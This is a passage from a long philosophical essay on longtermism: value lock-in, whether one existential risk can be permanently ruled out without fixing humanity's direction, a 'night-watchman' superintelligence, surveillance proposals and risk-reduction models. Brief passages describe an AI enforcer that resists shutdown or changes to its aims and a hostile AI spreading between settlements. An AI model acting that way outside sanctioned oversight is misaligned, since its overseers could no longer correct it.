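The meaning of a regime's goals may change even if the regime wants them to stay fixed. Finnveden and colleagues note that people usually have to state goals using other concepts, which can change as they learn more. For example, a state founded to serve the workers would have to decide who counts as a worker once machines did all the work. Another comment on MacAskill and Assadi's paper suggested that, because new evidence keeps changing concepts, AI systems with supposedly fixed values might drift through a vast range of values in the long run.

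An institution could ask fresh copies of its founders' minds to settle such cases, but those copies would have to learn about the new world before they could judge it, and their concepts might change as they learned. So some orders that look permanent may not be, which would reduce the number of stable states without making the remaining ones any more open to reflection.

Drift is also different from reflection. Officials might slowly come to count machines as workers while jailing anyone who asked whether serving the workers was a good aim. The state's goals would change without anyone having properly considered them. Drift might occasionally help reflection by accident, for instance if two groups of officials disagreed about who the workers were and each sought outside support. A regime that wanted to prevent this could choose one interpretation and enforce it.

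### Orders that protect people's choices

A better candidate for an exception is the kind of institution Finnveden and colleagues describe, one that only certain people's decisions can change. An example would be a federation whose machines guarantee free elections for ever and do nothing else. Rebels and invaders couldn't overthrow it, but voters could change every ordinary law.

If its citizens start well and reason well, the federation counts as good reflective governance and isn't an exception. It is an exception only if it stays open to argument but its citizens never get near a great future. That could easily happen, since, as Moorhouse and MacAskill observe, people may vote mainly to show loyalty to their group, and a majority may ban things it cares little about but a minority values highly.

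Elections mainly protect power, which is only one of the requirements for later reflection. If citizens always vote as their parents did, whatever they read or hear, their conclusions have no influence on the result. A permanent democracy could therefore lose later reflection even if it counted every vote honestly. It would still be easier to repair than a dictatorship, since a persuasive minority would only need to win over other voters. Openness of this kind may be fairly likely, because democracy is now so widely admired that most undemocratic governments pretend to practise it. But people who build lasting institutions may want either real elections or only the appearance of them.

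### When only part of the future closes

In the stable states discussed so far, one order governs everyone. MacAskill and Assadi think that different groups might instead settle different star systems and hold them indefinitely. An attacker would have to hit targets light-years away, while defenders could create protective clouds of dust or credibly threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. Some groups might then stop reflecting while others continued.

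Suppose a hundred groups take equal shares of the available resources, and each independently has a 70 per cent chance of ending its own reflection. The chance that they all do so is about 3 in 10 quadrillion, so reflection almost certainly survives somewhere. But on average, 70 per cent of the resources will belong to groups that can't reconsider how to use them. Whether such a future has cut "us" off from considering things properly depends on whether we care about reflection surviving somewhere or about the share of resources it can still guide. The share is the better measure for the value of the future, because a single colony that still reflects but has only one star can do little about the rest. The groups might also not be independent. If they all relied on the same AI advisers, they could all end reflection for the same reason.

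A closed group needn't deprive the open ones of much if it wants different things. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine people with ordinary values turning the Milky Way into a pleasant utopia, while people who want as much wellbeing as possible take every other reachable galaxy. Both groups get nearly everything they want. In 2026, Forethought's newsletter suggested a similar deal, in which people would follow current values in the region around us and use distant space to produce as much value as possible.

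Trade works less well between groups that each want every star they can get, unless some use of the stars satisfies both. It could also go badly wrong if one group threatened to create suffering unless others met its demands. A closed group can trade only if its leaders are still willing to bargain, and a group that regards any dealings with unbelievers as a sin would keep its stars whatever anyone offered.

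### Losing value and losing reflection

MacAskill and Assadi's argument about divided resources was part of a case against Dichotomy, the view that futures fall into two clusters of value, which they published in January 2026. Convergence is one possible reason to believe Dichotomy, and they reject two others.

The first argument is that value might have an upper limit low enough for almost any surviving civilisation to get near it. They reply that badness seems to have no such limit, so bad futures could still differ hugely. The second argument is that the best uses of resources might be more than a thousand times as good as typical ones, making every other use almost worthless. They are undecided about that, but argue that it wouldn't establish Dichotomy even if true, because groups with different aims might still divide the stars among themselves.

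Cotton-Barratt replied with his looser version, that most lock-ins leading away from the best outcomes leave less than a tenth of the possible value. If so, he added, these lock-ins would be existential catastrophes, and anyone following Maxipok would already have a reason to prevent them.

This claim differs from the one about reflection, because a civilisation can lose most of its value and still be able to reflect, or lose that ability and keep most of its value. An open society confined to a twentieth of the stars, with the rest unused, might reflect very well but achieve only 5 per cent of the possible value. MacAskill and Assadi's imagined world government, which makes the future 5 per cent worse, might permanently prevent people from rethinking how it governs them while leaving 95 per cent of the value.

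The two claims are connected if great futures depend on getting many decisions right. Take the earlier example of twenty decisions, each with an even chance of going right by luck. A civilisation that gets sixteen right and then stops reflecting has about a 6 per cent chance of getting the last four right. If only three remain, the chance is 12.5 per cent. So if a future with even one mistake is worth almost nothing compared with a future with none, ending reflection with four or more decisions left loses over nine tenths of the expected value. MacAskill and Assadi would dispute that condition, since a future with nineteen good decisions out of twenty might still be worth a great deal.

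The effect of a partial closure depends on the share of resources that stays with open groups. If they hold 30 per cent and use it superbly, and the closed groups do nothing actively terrible, the future has at least 30 per cent of its possible value. That loss is serious, but much smaller than the looser version of Dichotomy implies.

A reader of the paper pointed out that a very fine division would make the total easier to predict. If ten thousand equal groups each had an independent 30 per cent chance of using their share superbly, and the rest achieved nothing, the total would nearly always be between 29 and 31 per cent of the maximum. The reader thought this might support a focus on survival, because nobody could do much about the average once the groups had separated. But people could raise the average beforehand by ensuring that groups likely to keep reflecting received a larger share.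 After the division, those groups could keep reconsidering how to use what they had, but they couldn't reopen the question of who should have had the rest.

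## Whether one risk can be ruled out for ever without choosing a direction

People who disagree about what the future should be like may still agree that nobody must ever release an engineered plague. Permanent avoidance is an arrangement meant to prevent one named risk like this for ever while leaving other choices open. In *Beyond Maxipok*, Cotton-Barratt allows that something might achieve this "without otherwise making commitments on direction". The word "otherwise" is needed because ruling out a danger for ever is itself a commitment. It is still unsettled how many further commitments come with it.

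Political philosophers distinguish rules with a neutral justification from rules with neutral effects. A town can justify a ban on loud music after midnight to almost anyone, since everyone sleeps, but the ban harms nightclub owners far more than bakers. Preventing the end of civilisation is also easy to justify to people with very different values, because nearly all of them need civilisation to survive. Neutral effects are harder to achieve, because a permanent safeguard can change how people govern themselves and use their resources even if it leaves their values unchanged.

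### Ways of keeping a danger away

The simplest example is an enforced ban on a class of weapons. Rivals usually struggle to agree to one because each side fears that the other will cheat later. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that even powers that disagree about almost everything else could jointly design AI systems that embody their compromise, and give those systems the military means to enforce it.

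Eric Neyman's 2025 essay *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes such an enforcer in more detail. A night-watchman state, an idea that the philosopher Robert Nozick popularised, is a minimal government that protects people from violence and theft and does little else. Neyman's superintelligent version would keep the peace between countries and stop large-scale bioterrorism. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would warn Russia that the invasion could not succeed, and if Russia went ahead anyway, it would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. Neyman wants it to protect humanity during a dangerous transition. The major powers could change its duties or retire it by consensus, so it would be permanent only if they never did.

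Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considers protection against dangers that nobody has identified yet. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

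- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things.
- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- People and states have varied motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but if it is, general protection would require extremely effective preventive policing to stop individuals and strong global governance to stop states. He thinks this is a reason to develop both, but he doesn't claim that it outweighs the reasons against doing so.

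Ord's idea of existential security is broader still. *What is existential security?*, a forum post that collects passages from *The precipice*, quotes his definition of it as a place where existential risk "is low and stays low". Ord thinks zero risk is impossible and that aiming for it might do harm. But a steady low risk isn't enough, since with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each century, humanity would last only another hundred centuries on average. If the risk started at 1 per cent and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have about a 90 per cent chance of never suffering a catastrophe. At that rate, the risk per century would be below one in three million after a hundred centuries. Ord hopes to get there through better institutions, more understanding of the risks, and a more prudent and patient civilisation, so each generation could choose its own methods.

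Spreading through space puts people in so many distant places that no single disaster can kill them all, but it doesn't stop anyone from building or using a weapon. If each of ten settlements had an independent 10 per cent chance of destroying itself in a given century, the chance that all ten would do so would be one in 10 billion. The risks might not be independent, though, because a hostile AI system that could travel by radio might reach every settlement.

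Soares's advice in his essay on not leaving fingerprints on the future could apply to any of these plans. He was writing about AGI, and he thinks a small group may have to act to stop anyone from destroying the world with it. He wants that group to end the acute danger before anyone makes lasting decisions, and then to leave the question of what to do with the universe to a healthy process that allows for moral growth. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had fixed their morals for ever.

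This advice separates safety from direction by dealing with safety first, and it doesn't call for a permanent rule. But if other people could rebuild the dangerous technology, somebody would have to keep stopping them until the healthy process was finished. That might take centuries, and the temporary guardian would face the same problems as a permanent one.

Four questions help show how much of a civilisation's direction such a guardian would settle: who interprets the rule, who enforces it, what else they have to watch or forbid, and who gains power.

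### What the rule means

Even a ban on nuclear explosives has borderline cases, such as using one to push away an asteroid. Fast spacecraft raise a similar problem, since anything heavy that hits a planet at a tenth of the speed of light would act as a bomb, whatever its makers intended. Finnveden and colleagues think an AI system that enforces a weapons ban needn't decide every borderline case as its creators would have, as long as it stops all the flagrant uses and interferes with very few normal activities.

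That seems reasonable for a system that lasts a century. Over a million years, technology would keep turning borderline cases into normal ones. If travel between stars became as ordinary as driving, an early ruling about fast spacecraft would determine who could travel and where.

Neyman suggests two ways to settle unclear cases. The night watchman could simulate a particular panel of people and do what they would agree on, or it could work out a fair bargain between the world powers, in proportion to their power. Whoever chose the panel would have a lasting influence over the rule, and the bargain would favour countries that were already strong. Neyman recognises the related danger that, if the rules named the United States and China, those two might keep important roles even when hardly anyone lived there.

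People need to make a value judgement to recognise some risks. Existential catastrophe includes permanent dystopia as well as extinction. Whether extinction has happened is a matter of fact, but an institution in charge of existential security would have to decide which societies were dystopias. For example, some religious believers might think a permanently godless world had lost everything worthwhile, while other people living in it were happy with it.

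Avoiding a risk is especially hard to separate from choosing a direction when the risk is suffering. One reader of Soares's essay preferred fighting against bad futures to fighting for particular good ones, but admitted that keeping the future free also keeps torture possible. A permanent ban on torture would look like basic safety to people who care most about suffering. But someone would have to inspect every society and decide which minds can suffer to enforce it everywhere.

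### What else someone has to watch

How much a ban restricts people depends largely on the laws of physics. An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are hard to produce, so inspectors can focus on a few sites. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments there might close physics departments, ban glass, seize batteries and pay informers. A ban on atomic bombs would have the same wording in both worlds, but enforcing it in Bostrom's would affect every school and home.

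Secrecy would add to the problem. In Bostrom's story, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers the easy bomb and wants his colleagues to stop publishing related work. Few of them will listen unless he explains why, but if he explains, more people will know how to make the bomb. A government that banned the research would face the same choice. Citizens can't properly examine a permanent ban if nobody is allowed to tell them what it is for, so secrecy would weaken one of the requirements for later reflection.

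When dangerous ingredients are everywhere, the police have to watch people instead of materials. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can ask for an explanation or send police or a drone. He calculates that the system would take less than 1 per cent of world output if its cost fell to about $140 per person a year.

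Policing would have to be this thorough because one missed plotter could be enough. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to cause mass destruction and impossible to deter. In a population of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If each of them made one attempt, and any success would end civilisation, police who stopped 99.9 per cent of attempts would almost certainly fail. To have a 99 per cent chance of stopping every attempt, police could miss no more than about one in 800,000.

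One emergency measure Bostrom mentions is to lock up anyone who seems more than 1 per cent likely to try to destroy a city. About 99 in 100 prisoners close to that threshold would be innocent. He expects many people would support such a policy after losing a few great cities. Even with their support, it would not be neutral, because it would decide how a civilisation balances safety against liberty, which people have long disputed.

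### Who enforces the rule and who gains power

A country with a constitutional right to privacy might refuse to monitor its citizens. If a single person could start a pandemic that killed billions, Bostrom thinks other countries would have grounds to treat that country like a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, however well it governed itself in other ways. If monitoring were enforced permanently to prevent such pandemics, part of every country's constitution would be settled too, because no country could ever choose strong privacy again.

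Bostrom's argument also doesn't require a fair or elected enforcer. He says that, as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis is concerned, one superpower would be enough if it could impose safety on everyone else in an emergency. He also considers a global institution that abolishes all other nuclear arsenals but keeps its own in case anyone tries to rebuild theirs. He warns that political progress could end if a pernicious ideology or interest group captured a world government.

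Ord's existential security requires less concentration of power, because it relies on prudent habits and on institutions that can study risks without commanding anyone. But without an enforcer, nothing guarantees that the next generation will keep lowering the risk. It is hard to see how a plan of this kind could both leave power widely spread and come close to guaranteeing the result.

Even an incorruptible enforcer would change who gets what. A commenter on Neyman's essay pointed out that when countries negotiate, much depends on what happens if the talks fail, and at present the last resort is war. If the night watchman bans war, something else has to become the last resort. On Earth, countries could fall back on existing property rights, but that would favour whoever owned the most when the ban began over anyone with a strong army and a claim to someone else's land.

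Hardly any property rights exist in space. If settling a star required everyone's consent, even the smallest country could demand a great deal in return for agreeing, while a first-come rule might give nearly everything to the country with the best rockets. The commenter feared that the major powers would want property questions like these answered before they accepted a night watchman. Its designers might then have to decide much of the future's direction first, even though the night watchman was meant to postpone that decision.

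### What space settlement might fix

The distance between space settlements may protect ideas and institutions as well as lives, as Ben Millwood argued in reply to Hutchinson. Space settlement may therefore favour a particular direction, even though it looks like the most neutral option because it doesn't need a central enforcer and each settlement can make its own laws. Finnveden and colleagues think a civilisation could spread over many galaxies and still keep its original values, if each expedition carried them in a stable form. If two branches met again with different ways of doing things, they could settle their differences by procedures that their founders had stored for the purpose.

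That would be bad if the first settlers had poor values or institutions, as another commenter on Hutchinson's post feared. People could reduce this danger by sending settlers with many different outlooks, or by leaving most stars unclaimed until they had thought longer. But under either policy, someone would have to stop a country that wants to launch first.

A permanent weapons ban is also hard to combine with free settlement, because people beyond the enforcer's reach could build the banned weapon. If the weapon could strike from one star system to another, the enforcer would have to forbid unauthorised departures or send a guardian with every ship. If the weapon had a shorter range, the home system would be safe even if the ban stopped at its edge, but some settlers might still use the weapon on one another.

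### How narrow rules grow

Rules can widen, much as leaders who can hold power for ten years may find ways to hold it for twenty. Forethought describes a world that commits at first only to a minimal set of norms, which then lead step by step to much more thorough lock-in without anyone having a grand plan.

Neyman's list of duties for the night watchman shows how this could happen by reasonable steps. The night watchman's first duties are to prevent invasions and large-scale bioterrorism. A rival superintelligence could defeat it, so it must also inspect or prevent the training of other powerful AI systems. It must stop anyone from shutting it down or changing its aims, except by the agreed procedure. Neyman adds preventing premature claims to space, since he thinks a treaty from 1700 in which England gave up its claims to Canada in return for the Milky Way should not count today. The night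 watchman would also prevent extortion in international negotiations and AI-enforced authoritarianism.

Neyman hopes that the night watchman's role is limited enough to lock in almost nothing. The night watchman wouldn't decide how to use the stars, but to prevent extortion it would have to distinguish a threat from a hard bargain, and to prevent lock-in it would have to recognise when a government had become too secure. Another commenter worried about propaganda, because two superintelligent systems might try to disrupt each other's societies, and the line between legitimate and illegitimate influence is unclear. Each new duty makes the world safer in some way, but also requires the night watchman to make another political judgement.

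Governments can also widen a rule because doing so is convenient. Bostrom expects that a system able to detect mass murderers could also nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes, perhaps saving more money than it cost. Every later government would therefore have a reason to use it for other purposes. He suggests building such a system in advance and keeping it mostly switched off, but accepts that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", which a future ruler could turn on.

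As a safeguard, he considers making the system work only if several independent groups give permission, and showing officials only the information they need. This would make abuse harder, but it could also cause dangerous delays and make the system less reliable in an emergency. If five groups all had to agree, and each had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, the system would fail to start in about 5 per cent of real emergencies. That may be tolerable for solving burglaries, but it is far too high if a single failure could end civilisation.

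### When binding yourself gives you more choices

Even with these drawbacks, permanent rules may not always leave people less free. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the social theorist Jon Elster made the story of Ulysses a standard example of useful self-binding. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. Giving up control of the ship for a while lets him hear the song and survive.

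A peaceful generation might want to bind a frightened one in a similar way, by making sure it can't reach for a doomsday weapon in the middle of a war. But the crew unties Ulysses once the ship is past the danger, whereas permanent avoidance would never lift the restriction. And because the crew's ears are plugged with wax, Ulysses couldn't warn them if he saw another ship coming straight at them. Similarly, an enforcer that ignores every request to lift a ban will do so even when there are good reasons to lift it. Elster himself became more doubtful about comparing constitutions to Ulysses, and in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he stressed that people who write constitutions often want to bind others rather than themselves.

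Stephen Holmes, a political theorist, argued in the 1980s that constitutional rules can give people abilities as well as take them away. He compared them to the rules of grammar, which help people say things they couldn't say otherwise. A country that has settled how it holds elections can use them to decide other matters, instead of fighting over the procedure every time. Permanent avoidance could work the same way. People lose the option of using one terrible weapon, but those it would have killed can go on thinking, arguing and acting. This is a strong argument for rules that last a long time, but a weaker one for rules that nobody can change, because grammar keeps changing and most constitutions can be amended.

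In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people may need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Finnveden and colleagues mention a similar suggestion by Ord, that people might lock in a commitment to keep lock-in to a minimum. Anyone who wants to stay out of every bad stable state may need some such commitment. Even a small yearly chance of entering one adds up over time, and keeping that chance close to zero for ever involves some stability.

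Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, quotes another reason MacAskill gives. If everyone could see that nobody was going to lock in their values, they would feel less pressure to lock in their own first, and so less temptation to neglect safety or use military force. That benefit depends on people trusting the arrangement to last. A rival who expected it to collapse in ten years would still have a reason to prepare.

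Protecting openness isn't neutral either. In his review *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, Stein points out that openness and flexibility are themselves controversial values, which future generations may regret, although he thinks keeping possibilities open is still the most prudent way to respect their autonomy. A forum post, *Questions about Value Lock-in, Paternalism, and Empowerment*, raises the related difficulty of preserving "meaningful free choice" without judging which things are meaningful. It connects this to the paradox of tolerance, which is that a society may have to be intolerant of intolerance to stay tolerant. So defenders of openness have to argue for it as they would for any other value.

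### People who disagree and people not yet born

Unlike Ulysses's decision to bind himself, a permanent worldwide ban would bind many people who never agreed to it. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron developed this objection in *Law and Disagreement* (1999), which was mainly about bills of rights that judges enforce against elected parliaments. If someone gives a friend their car keys before drinking, the friend can refuse to return them that night and still respect the owner's judgement. Waldron contrasts this with a woman who settles on a religious faith, locks up her theology books and gives a friend the key. If she later has real doubts and wants to read the books, a friend who refuses to return the key is taking one side in her argument with herself. Waldron thinks disputes about rights are usually more like the second case, because a majority that makes its view permanent stops people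 who disagree in good faith from changing the law.

Waldron's objection has little force against the bare aim of preventing extinction, since hardly anyone wants extinction. Bostrom likewise limits his case for stronger policing to acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. But people can agree that nobody should release a plague and still disagree about whether to wear cameras, which experiments to forbid, or whether to trust the world's strongest country. The objection applies fully to those choices. Even 99 per cent support would leave 80 million opponents in a population of 8 billion, and today's majority may be tiny compared with everyone a permanent rule would bind.

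Schliesser makes a similar complaint about MacAskill and his movement. He thinks they presume to act as partial legislators for humanity without authority from the living or the unborn. He argues that taking moral disagreement seriously means tolerating even people who are closed-minded or who want to take no moral risks. He also draws on Chandran Kukathas's idea that people have a basic interest in not having to take part in things they find repugnant. Someone might accept that a surveillance system saves lives and still find it intolerable to work for it or wear its tag, but a system that needs everyone's participation can't exempt conscientious objectors.

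Thomas Jefferson stated the objection on behalf of later generations in a 1789 letter to James Madison. He wrote that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", and that the dead have no rights over it. Using mortality tables, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that long. He thought the power to repeal a law was not enough, because repeal is difficult in practice. Madison replied that the living benefit from what the dead have built, that some debts are worth passing on because they pay for things later generations need, and that government would be unstable if constitutions and laws lapsed at regular intervals.

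Jefferson's phrase gives some support to Madison's side, because a usufruct is a right to use property without ruining it. Even on Jefferson's view, a generation that releases a plague or a doomsday weapon exceeds its rights. It also controls its successors more completely than any ban could, by preventing them from existing. But this argument only supports a duty to leave later people a habitable world. They could fulfil that duty by their own methods, so the argument doesn't show that the dead may choose the guardian, the definitions and the punishments for them.

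People could also let the safeguard expire unless each generation renews it. Forethought suggests that a global convention could begin with a constitution that lasts only a year, and then renegotiate it. Jefferson would probably approve of regular renewal, but it makes permanence less likely. If a ban came up for renewal every 19 years and each generation had a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping it, it would have only about a 59 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand years without a gap. People might restore the ban before anyone used the weapon, but they would no longer have ruled the danger out.

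### Degrees of neutrality

A permanent defence against asteroids would be one of the more neutral arrangements. Its operators could easily tell what counted as a threat, and they wouldn't need to watch anyone's private life. But equipment that can push an asteroid away from the Earth might also push a harmless one towards it, so somebody would have to control the equipment.

A ban on a weapon made from rare materials would settle a little more, because inspectors would need access to certain sites and the rule would favour countries content with the existing balance of power. A ban on something that anyone could make at home would settle much more, including how much privacy people have and perhaps which sciences they may study. A permanent rule against dystopia or lock-in would settle even more, because the people enforcing it would have to judge whole societies.

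Space settlement is hard to place on the same scale, because it might leave each group almost completely free to govern itself while fixing for ever how much of the universe each group has.

The major powers could retire Neyman's night watchman if they concluded it had been a mistake, so it would leave much more of the future open than an identical system that nobody could remove. But they might also retire it foolishly, and the danger could then return. Making an arrangement easier to correct usually makes it less certain to last, so the most neutral forms of permanent avoidance tend to be the least certain to be permanent.

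## Permanent avoidance and robust risk reduction compared

Cotton-Barratt guesses that even if people found a fairly neutral way to rule out one danger for ever, it would typically look no better than robust risk reduction. Robust risk reduction means lowering a risk within the Foresight Horizon by methods that work in many scenarios and bind no one for ever. Whether he is right depends on what such methods can achieve, how much of the danger lies in the distant future, and who will be there to deal with it.

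### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020), which he co-wrote, illustrates what robust work involves. It describes three layers of defence that a danger has to get through before it kills everyone. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to start, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience helps enough people to survive a global catastrophe and rebuild.

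Keeping dangerous information from a terrorist group that wants to release an engineered virus is prevention. Detecting an outbreak early and acting on plans made in advance are response, and speed matters because epidemics grow exponentially. Isolated communities that grow their own food add resilience, since the virus may never reach them.

A danger has to get past every layer to cause extinction, so its probability of doing so is a product:

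$$P = p_1\,p_2\,p_3.$$

Here $p_1$ is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, $p_2$ the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and $p_3$ the chance that the global catastrophe kills everyone. If these are 10, 20 and 5 per cent, the risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent. Halving any one of them halves the risk, and halving all three divides it by eight.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise people to ask which of these probabilities their money can halve the most times. This is rarely one that is close to 100 per cent. For example, hardly anything could stop the damage from a large asteroid impact from becoming global, so people should spend their money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. Cheap improvements in any layer eventually run out, so anyone with a large enough budget should usually spread it across all three layers.

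Some robust risk reduction also protects people from dangers that nobody has identified. People used asbestos widely before they learned that it damaged their health, and a new technology might do far more harm before anyone noticed. Nobody can permanently ban a danger they haven't thought of, but shelters and food stores might still help people survive it.

The paper also recommends dealing with conditions that weaken many defences at once. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted so much traffic to this one that planes had to taxi on the runway used for take-off. Similarly, a regional war that never spreads can still leave humanity less safe by making governments less willing to cooperate.

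Some kinds of permanent avoidance might weaken these defences. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count the permanent loss of an important social capability as a possible route to extinction. They give the example of a social structure that prevents people from adapting to new circumstances. Such a society might take thousands of years to die out. Even an enforcer that did its job perfectly could therefore raise the total risk of extinction if it made people slower to deal with other threats.

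Relying on a single enforcer might also reduce resilience. *No Place to Hide?* studied which parts of the world could best withstand disasters such as nuclear war, volcanic eruptions and pandemics, and found no place that is resilient to all of them. Australia did well in the widest range of scenarios, but even it would need continued trade and cooperation. The features that most often helped included isolation, self-sufficiency in food, good government and decentralisation, which limits the harm from any single failure. Many of these features conflict, so robust risk reduction involves trade-offs too.

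It can also be hard to tell which measures reduce risk at all. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* objected that nobody knows how to reduce existential risk, since either slowing AI development or pressing on with it might turn out to be safer. This is a problem for both approaches, but it is worse for a permanent rule, because people who chose wrongly couldn't change course.

### Who would deal with later risks

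Cotton-Barratt's guess makes sense given his picture of the future, although he doesn't spell out the connection. People have to survive until the Foresight Horizon whatever they hope to do afterwards, and robust work helps them do that. A permanent arrangement made today doesn't add much, whether or not good reflective governance then takes over. If it does, it will want to avoid major traps, will know far more about the dangers of its time than anyone knows today, and could set up its own permanent ban if needed. If something like a thoughtful paperclipper takes over instead, the future will probably be worth little, so protecting it would achieve little.

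Both parts of this argument could fail. A government may want to remove a danger but be unable to. And MacAskill and Assadi argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* that the value of the future could easily fall between almost nothing and nearly the best possible. If they are right, futures without good reflective governance may be well worth protecting.

### If the danger never passes

A simple model shows why permanence can matter. It comes from Ord, and the philosopher David Thorstad examines it in *High risk, low reward* (2023). Every century has the same value, $v$, and the same probability of existential catastrophe, $q$, and a catastrophe ends all value. The future is then worth

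$$v\,\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

At a risk of 20 per cent a century, humanity probably won't last long, so the future is worth only as much as 4 centuries. If people cut this century's risk by a tenth, to 18 per cent, and the risk then returns to 20 per cent, the future is worth 4.1 centuries. If they cut the risk by a tenth in every century, the future is worth about 4.56 centuries, so the permanent cut gains more than five times as much.

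Thorstad argues that both gains are small, as part of his case against the view that reducing existential risk is astronomically important. Even eliminating this century's risk would add only one century's worth of value. But choosing between two ways of reducing risk requires comparing their gains, and the comparison depends on how high the risk is. At 1 per cent a century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth still adds only a tenth of a century's value, while cutting every century's risk by a tenth adds about 11 centuries' worth. In this model, the permanent cut would be the better choice even if it lowered the value of every century by almost 10 per cent.

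The effects of robust work can last longer than a century, though. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, by Muñoz Morán, extends the model to reductions of different lengths. Suppose the risk is cut by a tenth for ten centuries, which is about as far ahead as Cotton-Barratt thinks anyone can reason. If the risk starts at 20 per cent a century, this raises the value of the future to about 4.48 centuries, which is 86 per cent of the gain from a permanent cut. Humanity has only about a one in seven chance of surviving those ten centuries, so the risk afterwards makes little difference. If the risk starts at 1 per cent a century, humanity will probably survive them, and the ten-century cut achieves only about 9 per cent of the permanent gain. Permanence therefore matters most when people are likely to outlast any temporary measure but would still face enough risk afterwards to end their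 future early.

Permanent avoidance removes only one danger, and the dangers that remain limit the benefit. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, illustrates this with Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the cost-effectiveness of spending $250 billion to cut biological risk by 1 per cent. In one of their models, the expected number of biological catastrophes is between 0.005 and 0.02 a century, humanity would otherwise last a million years, and each year of human life saved costs between 13 cents and $5. When Thorstad adds enough other dangers to bring the total risk to 20 per cent a century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the cut also lasts for only one century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. The lasting cut is still about five times better value, but other dangers greatly reduce the benefit of both.

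Keeping risk low for ever is also much harder than lowering it for a while. Thorstad treats it as a problem of coordination between generations. If people want an average risk of one in a million per generation, and one generation runs a risk of one in ten, then 100,000 others would have to run no risk to make up for it. Each generation would suffer only a tiny part of the harm from a catastrophe, and none can punish its successors for being careless. A permanent enforcer could in principle stop generations from being careless, which is an advantage over robust risk reduction, but it would have to succeed in every century to deliver the full benefit.

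### If the danger passes by itself

The constant-risk model may be too pessimistic about the distant future. According to the time of perils hypothesis, often credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan, existential risk will stay high for a few centuries and then drop to a low level if humanity survives. *High risk, low reward* works out what this would mean for ordinary safety work. If the risk is 20 per cent in each of the next two centuries and 0.1 per cent a century after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of value, compared with a tenth of a century under constant risk. If the later risk is 0.01 per cent, the same cut is worth 160 centuries.

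The dangerous period has to be short, however. If it lasts twenty centuries and the later risk is 0.1 per cent, the same cut is worth only 0.4 centuries. Thorstad compares this to someone who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. It makes sense for that person to put a lot of effort into surviving if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and may as well enjoy the time they have left.

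Permanent avoidance is worth much less if the time of perils ends by itself. Suppose an arrangement cuts the risk by a tenth in both dangerous centuries, and the danger it guards against then disappears. If the later risk is 0.1 per cent a century, the arrangement gains about 32 centuries of value. Ordinary work that cut the risk by a tenth over the same two centuries would gain exactly as much, without leaving an enforcer in place afterwards.

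If the named danger still causes a tenth of the remaining risk, however, ruling it out for ever gains about 107 centuries, because in this model even a tiny constant risk eventually ends humanity. A forum comment, *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, criticises a similar model for this feature. If the risk after the perils stayed at one in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving another million years would be about one in $10^{43}$, so the model practically assumes that a technologically advanced civilisation can't last. If people instead keep lowering the risk, as they would under Ord's existential security, the total later risk could be small, and permanent avoidance would prevent little.

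People disagree about whether the danger will pass by itself. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) suggest that technological progress could reduce risk by producing better safety technology and by making society richer and therefore willing to pay more for safety. Risk might then rise for a while before it falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

Thorstad had already replied to an earlier version of this argument by Aschenbrenner, which treated consumption as the source of risk. He pointed out that people who think existential risk is high mostly blame new technology. He also thought that countries would spend too little on safety, since each gets only part of the benefit. He doubted that settling space would help soon, because anyone who could release a pandemic that killed everyone on Earth could probably also get the pathogen to Mars. He left aside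 the possibility that AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single body that could manage the risks. The danger would then end because that body removed it, rather than passing by itself.

These doubts seem to favour permanent avoidance over temporary work, since they suggest that later risk will stay high. But in a forum reply, Thorstad accepted that even a one in a million chance of a strong version of the time of perils hypothesis can, on many assumptions, give existential risk reduction astronomical value. A future that becomes safe would last so much longer than one that stays dangerous that even a small chance of it can account for most of the expected value.

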